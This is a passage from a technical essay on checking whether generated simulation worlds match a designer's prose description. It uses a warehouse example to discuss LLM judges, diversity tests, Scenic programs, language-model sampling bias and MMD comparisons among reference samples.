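| Judge | Kappa per requirement | Kappa per description |
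|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1, shown four views | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1, shown four views | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 with tools (LEGO-Eval) | 0.66 | 0.63 |

LEGO-Eval, the researchers' own method, lets the model call 21 tools that look up an object's properties, measure spatial relationships or render a particular view. Giving GPT-4.1 a full written list of the scene's contents didn't help, so the gain came from looking up the right facts for each requirement. In one case, a judge without tools correctly ruled that a laptop and a flashlight weren't facing the same direction, but the scene contained neither object.

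Tam and colleagues use a vision-language model only for claims that they can't check by geometry. On 500 scenes, their method agreed with people on 94.6% of the spatial relationships between objects, which it checks mostly by geometry, and on 83.5% of attributes such as colour, which the model assesses from images. The kappas were 0.72 and 0.56. When Kang and colleagues tried the same method on their own scenes, its kappa was only 0.12 per requirement, even after they left out the 41% of requirements that it couldn't handle. Labelling some of one's own worlds is therefore a much better way to check a judge than relying on its published accuracy.

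The judge's errors also varied between generators. On 20 scenes from each of five generators, LEGO-Eval's agreement with people ranged from 73% to 90%. It overestimated the share of satisfied requirements for every generator, by 1 to 7 points. The generator with the largest overestimate ranked fourth according to people but second according to LEGO-Eval. With so few scenes, chance may explain some of this, but it is the kind of error Fiedler warns about. The three people who checked these scenes agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, so the human labels aren't perfect either.

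#### Videos

Evidence about videos of generated tasks is older and weaker. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, gave a vision-language model eight frames from a video of a simulated robot and asked whether the robot had completed its task. They compared the model's scores with people's scores on ten tasks from two generators, RoboGen and GenSim. GPT-4V's scores were somewhat related to people's, but the scores of two open models weren't. When models judged whether a scene matched its task, some combinations of models did well on RoboGen but badly on GenSim, which shows its scenes from above.

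Current models are much stronger than GPT-4V, but seeing only a few still frames would limit them too. The designer asked for people "walking through", and eight widely spaced frames may not show whether a person is walking or standing still. If the generator stores people's positions, a short program can measure their movement directly.

### One perfect warehouse, repeated

A high score for matching the text doesn't show that a generator has the right distribution. If a generator produces the same cluttered warehouse with a person in it every time, each world matches the parts of the description that apply to a single world. The generator fails only on the proportions, because its night share is either 0% or 100% and all its worlds contain a person instead of at most half.

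The early human studies measured only this kind of match. *Language Conditioned Traffic Generation* (Tan, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) introduced LCTGen, which turns a written description into a traffic scene. GPT-4 first converts the text into a list of numbers for the road and each vehicle, and a second network places the vehicles and moves them. Twelve people compared LCTGen's scenes with those of two other generators, using 38 real crash reports and 40 short descriptions such as "most cars are driving fast". They preferred LCTGen's scene at least 90% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its scenes 3.86 on average for the crash reports and 4.29 for the short descriptions.

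The comparison was easy to win because one of the competing methods, TrafficGen, never received the text. The average score of 3.86 also doesn't identify which claims a scene failed to match. People scored each scene against its own text, so the scores can't measure how scenes vary when the text leaves a detail open. One crash report describes a vehicle as moving but doesn't give its speed, and GPT-4 filled in ten metres per second. If it used that speed for every such report, each scene would still match its text, but an agent trained on the scenes would see far too little variation in speed.

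Chen, Xu and colleagues measured quality and diversity separately, and found that a generator could do well on one and badly on the other. RoboGen had high scores for completed tasks, but all its recordings of a given task began from the same state. A robot policy trained on them never succeeded when the researchers varied the objects and starting positions. Language models have the same weakness. When Reif and colleagues asked one for short biographies of made-up historical figures, any one of the biographies would have been a good answer, but most of the figures were called Elara.

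Testing the proportions catches a generator that repeats a single warehouse, but not one that cycles through three cluttered warehouses. If one of the three is set at night and has a person in it, and the other two are set in daylight and have no people, then all four claims hold: every world is cluttered, every world is a warehouse, a third are at night and a third contain people. This distribution fits the sentence, so no test of the sentence can reject it, however many worlds the designer checks.

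The designer therefore has to add a claim about variety, for example that two randomly chosen worlds share a floor plan with probability at most 1 in 1,000. A sample of 200 worlds contains 19,900 pairs, so the designer should expect no more than about 20 matching pairs. The generator with three warehouses would produce more than 6,000.

The claim has to name what should vary. Chen, Xu and colleagues also tried a general measure of diversity based on the similarity of written task descriptions, and its results depended heavily on which language model measured the similarity. Floor plans are easier to compare, but a generator could pass a check on floor plans and still put the same three pallets in every aisle. If pallet positions matter for the robot's task, they need a separate claim.

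## Building a reference sample from a prose description

A two-sample test can catch faults in generated worlds that still fit the one-sentence warehouse description, but it needs reference worlds, and the designer has none. Whoever builds these worlds has to decide everything the description leaves open, such as how wide the aisles are and whether people also walk through at night. Those decisions can come from a program, a language model, the designer's judgement or records of real use.

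### Compiling the sentence into a program

Scenic is a programming language for describing random scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, apply it mostly to road traffic, but also to planning a robot's movements. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes and over how the objects in them behave. For the warehouses, a program in this style (in plain words, not real Scenic code) might be:

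```
lighting: night with probability 1/3, otherwise day
people: one to three with probability 0.3, otherwise none
pallets in the aisles: 5 to 24, all numbers equally likely
aisle width: 2 to 4 metres, all widths equally likely
require: a free path from the robot to the box
```

Only the number in the first line comes from the designer's sentence. The other lines are assumptions, and anyone who reads the program can object to them. The line about people doesn't depend on the lighting, so people are as common at night as by day, and 10% of the worlds are dark and contain a person. If the designer meant something else, this line would need to change.

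The last line has a less visible effect, similar to deleting worlds that fail to run. Suppose half of the scenes have up to 14 pallets, and a free path exists in 90% of those scenes and in 50% of the others. The less cluttered half then makes up 64% of the sample. The designer should therefore measure the shares in the sampled worlds instead of taking them from the program.

A program of this kind can sample from P directly, so generating 20,000 reference worlds takes only computing time. Any property the program leaves out takes a default chosen by the software library's developers. In the traffic library of Fremont and colleagues, for example, a car with no stated position appears at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic.

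Language models can write such programs. Elmaaroufi, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*, used more than 500 reports of crashes involving self-driving cars in California. A model plays three crash-reconstruction experts who debate which objects matter. It then generates questions about details the report may omit, such as speeds. The experts answer with a fact if the report contains one, and otherwise with a probability distribution that is wider when they are less confident.

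This suits crash reports better than the warehouse sentence. A crash happened in only one way, and the spread among the reference worlds represents uncertainty about which. The warehouse designer wants variety for its own sake, so a model confident about what a typical warehouse looks like would produce reference worlds that are too similar.

Other systems don't vary the missing details at all. When *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) isn't confident that the text specifies the weather, it chooses a clear noon, so a reference sample built this way from a description that doesn't mention lighting would contain no night worlds. *Chat2Scenic* was tested on 123 traffic scenarios. With its best setup, 76% of the generated programs ran, and people gave those an average score of 76% for matching the description, or 58% overall. Moving objects were the weakest part. *ScenicRules* (2026)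 also found that errors persisted in spatial relations and complex behaviour.

The approach has also been used outside traffic. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier system, PiLoT, that turns descriptions into probabilistic programs, samples scenes consistent with them and runs these in a physics simulator. *SR-Platform* (Lim, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a commercial system that turns a request, such as one for a warehouse aisle, into a simulated scene, typically in about a minute. Language models set the room's size, the objects and their positions. But the system returns one finished scene, with no probabilities for the designer to review, so a sample built from 200 runs would reflect the scenes the language models tend to generate.

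Sometimes the rules of the world also have to come from the text. In *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), one agent searches the web for details that the description omits, and another writes the world as a program. Two more agents test the program, one with small automatic checks and the other by trying to complete tasks in it, which can reveal unreachable goals. On 103 planning problems, 93% of the programs were valid, compared with 46% when the same model (GPT-4.1-mini) wrote them directly. *Agent2World* produces one set of rules, so the designer still has to add a distribution over layouts. The web search also fills gaps with typical details, which may not be the ones the designer wants.

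### Asking a language model for samples

Although it seems simpler to ask a language model for 200 descriptions of warehouses, a third of them at night, and build those, doing so leaves every other detail to the model. The descriptions may not even match the requested rates.

*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) documented the problem in three models of the time. Gemma and Llama-2 each chose five more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from one to ten, and Gemma chose Anya 40% of the time when asked for a random first name. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 200 names drawn from US birth records. Before tuning, 1,000 draws contained between 129 and 225 different names. After tuning, they contained between 442 and 490, compared with 714 in a sample from the records themselves. Most of the names the tuned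 models produced weren't among the 200. This is encouraging for a designer who already has 200 examples, but the method can't be used with only a one-sentence description because it needs examples to train on.

Newer models have the same weakness. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, wrote 448 problems that each ask for one random draw. Some name the distribution, while others describe a situation or show a short program. The researchers put each problem to a model 100 times in separate conversations and compared the answers with 10,000 true draws, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A model passes a problem if the p-value is at least 0.0001. These are the shares of problems that some of the models passed, for different numbers of draws:

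| Model | 2 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 95% | 89% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 89% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 88% | 63% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 77% | 34% | 5% |
| Python's random number generator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test is easy to pass. By a rough calculation, with 100 draws, a model fails only if the cumulative shares differ by more than about 22 percentage points somewhere. A model that chose night 12 times in 100 instead of 33 would still pass.

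Letting the four tested models reason before answering raised the 100-draw score by at most 3.5 points. Raising the sampling temperature helped more. On the text and code problems, Nemotron scored 5% at a temperature of 0.1 and 40% at 1.2. But for OLMo-3 7B, a weaker model, a higher temperature also produced more answers far from the target.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested separately whether a language model knows a distribution and whether it can sample from it. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could name the type and parameters of the requested distribution for at least 90% of the targets in five of six families. Yet when asked to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Larger untrained models did no better on the test with new families. The best remedy without training was to choose the temperature for each target using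 the right answer, and this removed only 19% of the error.

Their training method uses MMD's witness function. The model draws 64 answers to the same prompt, and each answer x gets the reward

2 × (target probability of x − share of the other 63 answers equal to x)

If the target is one third night and only 10 of the 64 answers are night, each night answer gets a reward of 2 × (1/3 − 9/63), or about 0.38, and each day answer gets about −0.35. Training therefore makes night more likely. Giving all 64 answers the same reward for how well the group matches the target would teach the model nothing, because the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.

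The researchers measured the error as the total variation distance from the target, minus the distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. These are the medians before and after training:

| Targets | Before | After | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 | 79% |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 67% |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 36% |

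The first two rows leave out one family, Zipf, which has many rare outcomes. Ordinary supervised training on the stated probabilities did better on the first two rows and slightly worse on the third, but it lowered the model's score by 10 points on a test of general knowledge and by 23 on a test of following instructions. The witness method barely changed either score.

The results were better for questions with at most six possible answers, which are more like choosing a warehouse's attributes. In Arabi and colleagues' experiments, training on such questions removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same two types and 61% to 72% on a type that the model hadn't seen. When the model had to infer the probabilities from the prompt, training removed 56% to 69%. Even so, the model trained on the main task gave the 0.5% coin a 4% chance of heads.

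A warehouse designer can avoid most of this trouble by having the language model propose the distributions and an ordinary program draw the samples. The model should name each distribution's type and parameters rather than list probabilities, because in the experiments its listed probabilities were as wrong as its samples. This works for attributes that someone can list, such as lighting and the number of pallets, but not for a free-form description of a floor plan. Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future work. For such descriptions, the designer could first draw as many attributes as possible with the program and then have the model write a description that fits them, so that the model's biases affect only the remaining details.

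### Worlds the designer builds or chooses

The designer can build the reference worlds, or look through existing ones and keep those that fit. This is the only method that captures wishes the designer never put into words, but a person can make only so many worlds. The table shows how a small reference sample limits the tests, even with an unlimited supply of generated worlds. It assumes that under P a third of the worlds are dark and 10% are dark and contain a person, and that the designer uses one-sided tests at the 5% level.

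| Reference worlds | Chance that none is dark with a person | Power if 10% of Q is at night | Power if 20% of Q is at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | about 45% | about 20% |
| 20 | 12% | about 85% | about 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 98% | about 65% |

If the reference sample has no dark world with a person in it, the test can't detect that a generator never makes one. The benchmark by Abaskohi and colleagues shows the same effect on real models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 77% of the problems with 10 draws and 5% with 100, although the sampler was the same.

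Fremont and colleagues suggest adding random noise to a single example to produce more examples. This gives the robot more training data, but for the test, ten noisy copies of one warehouse are still close to one observation.

People's choices also distort the rates. A designer who builds 20 worlds might make ten of them dark because dark ones seem important, and the test would then treat one half as the intended share. People also run out of ideas. When Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues needed occupations beginning with the letter A, they could think of only 17. It helps if a program draws a short specification for each world, such as "night, one person, 12 pallets", and the designer builds exactly that. The designer still decides the details, but the rates match the stated ones apart from chance.

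Choosing reference worlds from the generator's own output is quicker but defeats the purpose, because the sample can't include any kind of world that the generator never makes.

### Records of real use

The designer could sample from records of what robots or people have done instead of working from the description, so the details come from past users.

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MintAct*, did something close to this for an Apple agent that operates phones and computers. A language model read recordings of people and agents using devices and named the skills in each, such as scrolling a list. A second pass merged duplicates and grouped the skills. For each group, a coding agent adapted a copy of a simulated operating system so that an agent could practise those skills. This produced 3,348 environments with about 16,300 tasks.

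These recordings came from existing research datasets, whose creators had already decided what to include. The method uses the recordings to identify which skills to cover, but a reference sample would also need to preserve how often each skill occurs.

The environments helped an agent with little experience. Training only in them raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 48% to 60%. But a version that had already learned from recordings in AndroidWorld fell from 64% to 60% after the same training. The environments evidently weren't as good for training as AndroidWorld itself, even though their choice of skills resembled real use.

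Real use may also differ from what the designer wants. If only a tenth of the records come from night shifts but the intended share is a third, each night record needs a weight of about 3.3 and each other record about 0.74. Weighting reduces precision, so for estimating averages, 200 weighted records are worth roughly 125 unweighted ones. It also can't add events that never happened, such as a person walking through on a night shift that only robots work.

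*TRACE* (2026) instead builds environments for the skills that the agent lacks. That may be a good way to train, but the target changes as the agent improves, so it can't serve as a fixed reference.

### When the reference and the generator share an error

Suppose a language model writes the reference worlds and a generator from the same model family makes the worlds under test. If both put 10% of the warehouses at night because both learned that warehouses are mostly bright, a test that compares them will find no difference, however many worlds it uses. In terms of mean embeddings,

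reference = intended + shared error + the reference's own error

generated = intended + shared error + the generator's own error

MMD measures the distance between these two, so the shared error cancels. More worlds only make the test surer of the wrong answer.

Using a model from another company is only a partial defence. Gemma comes from Google and Llama-2 from Meta, yet both chose five more than 60% of the time. Their total variation distance from each other is therefore below 0.4, while each is more than 0.5 from the uniform distribution that the prompt specified. Mistral most often chose eight, so model families don't always share a bias. This evidence is indirect because it comes from old models and a toy task. How often current families make the same mistakes about worlds is an open question.

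Giving one model several roles doesn't help either. In the work of Elmaaroufi and colleagues, a single model plays all three crash experts in a debate, and in the system of Hu and colleagues, one model plays both the developer and the testers. MintAct uses the same language model to reward the agent in the synthetic environments and to score it on the held-out ones, so an error in how that model judges success would raise both the reward and the held-out score.

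### Distances among several references

One proposal for exposing such errors, not yet an established method, is to have several authors build reference samples from the same sentence and test the samples against each other before comparing them with the generator's output. Each author works without seeing the others' samples and fills the gaps in the sentence from a different source. If the samples differ by more than chance would explain, the sentence probably left something important unspecified, and the distance between the samples shows how much.

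Suppose the designer collects three references, A, B and C, of 200 worlds each. A and B come from programs written by two different companies' language models, and a warehouse manager built C by hand. The generator under test never puts people in dark warehouses.

| World | A | B | C | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, with a person | 20 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Night, nobody | 47 | 42 | 67 | 65 |
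| Day, with a person | 40 | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| Day, nobody | 93 | 96 | 73 | 73 |

All three references fit the sentence. About a third of the worlds in each are at night, and about 30% contain a person. With the kernel that matches worlds exactly, the MMDs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | | |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | |
| Generator | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Two samples of this size from one distribution are typically about 0.08 apart, and a permutation test corrected for three comparisons would reject above roughly 0.16. The test therefore detects no difference between A and B, but C differs from both. The first row of counts shows why. The manager's night shift is fully automated, so the manager didn't consider that people might walk through in the dark, while both language models applied "sometimes" to day and night.

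The majority should not decide, since A and B may agree only because the two models share an assumption, and C may reflect real warehouses better. A large distance can also come from a mistake, so each author should list their assumptions. The designer should then answer the question that the disagreement raises and rewrite the sentence.

If the test also compared aisle width, all three references might differ, because each author had to invent a range. The attribute tests used to locate a difference can turn these differences into a list of questions for the designer. For each question, the designer either states a preference or declares the attribute irrelevant and drops it from the feature map.

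In this example, a designer with only C would have found no fault in the generator, while one with only A or B would have rejected it. If the designer decides that people should also appear at night, the designer has to rebuild C, and the generator fails. If people should appear only by day, A and B were wrong and the generator's pattern was correct.
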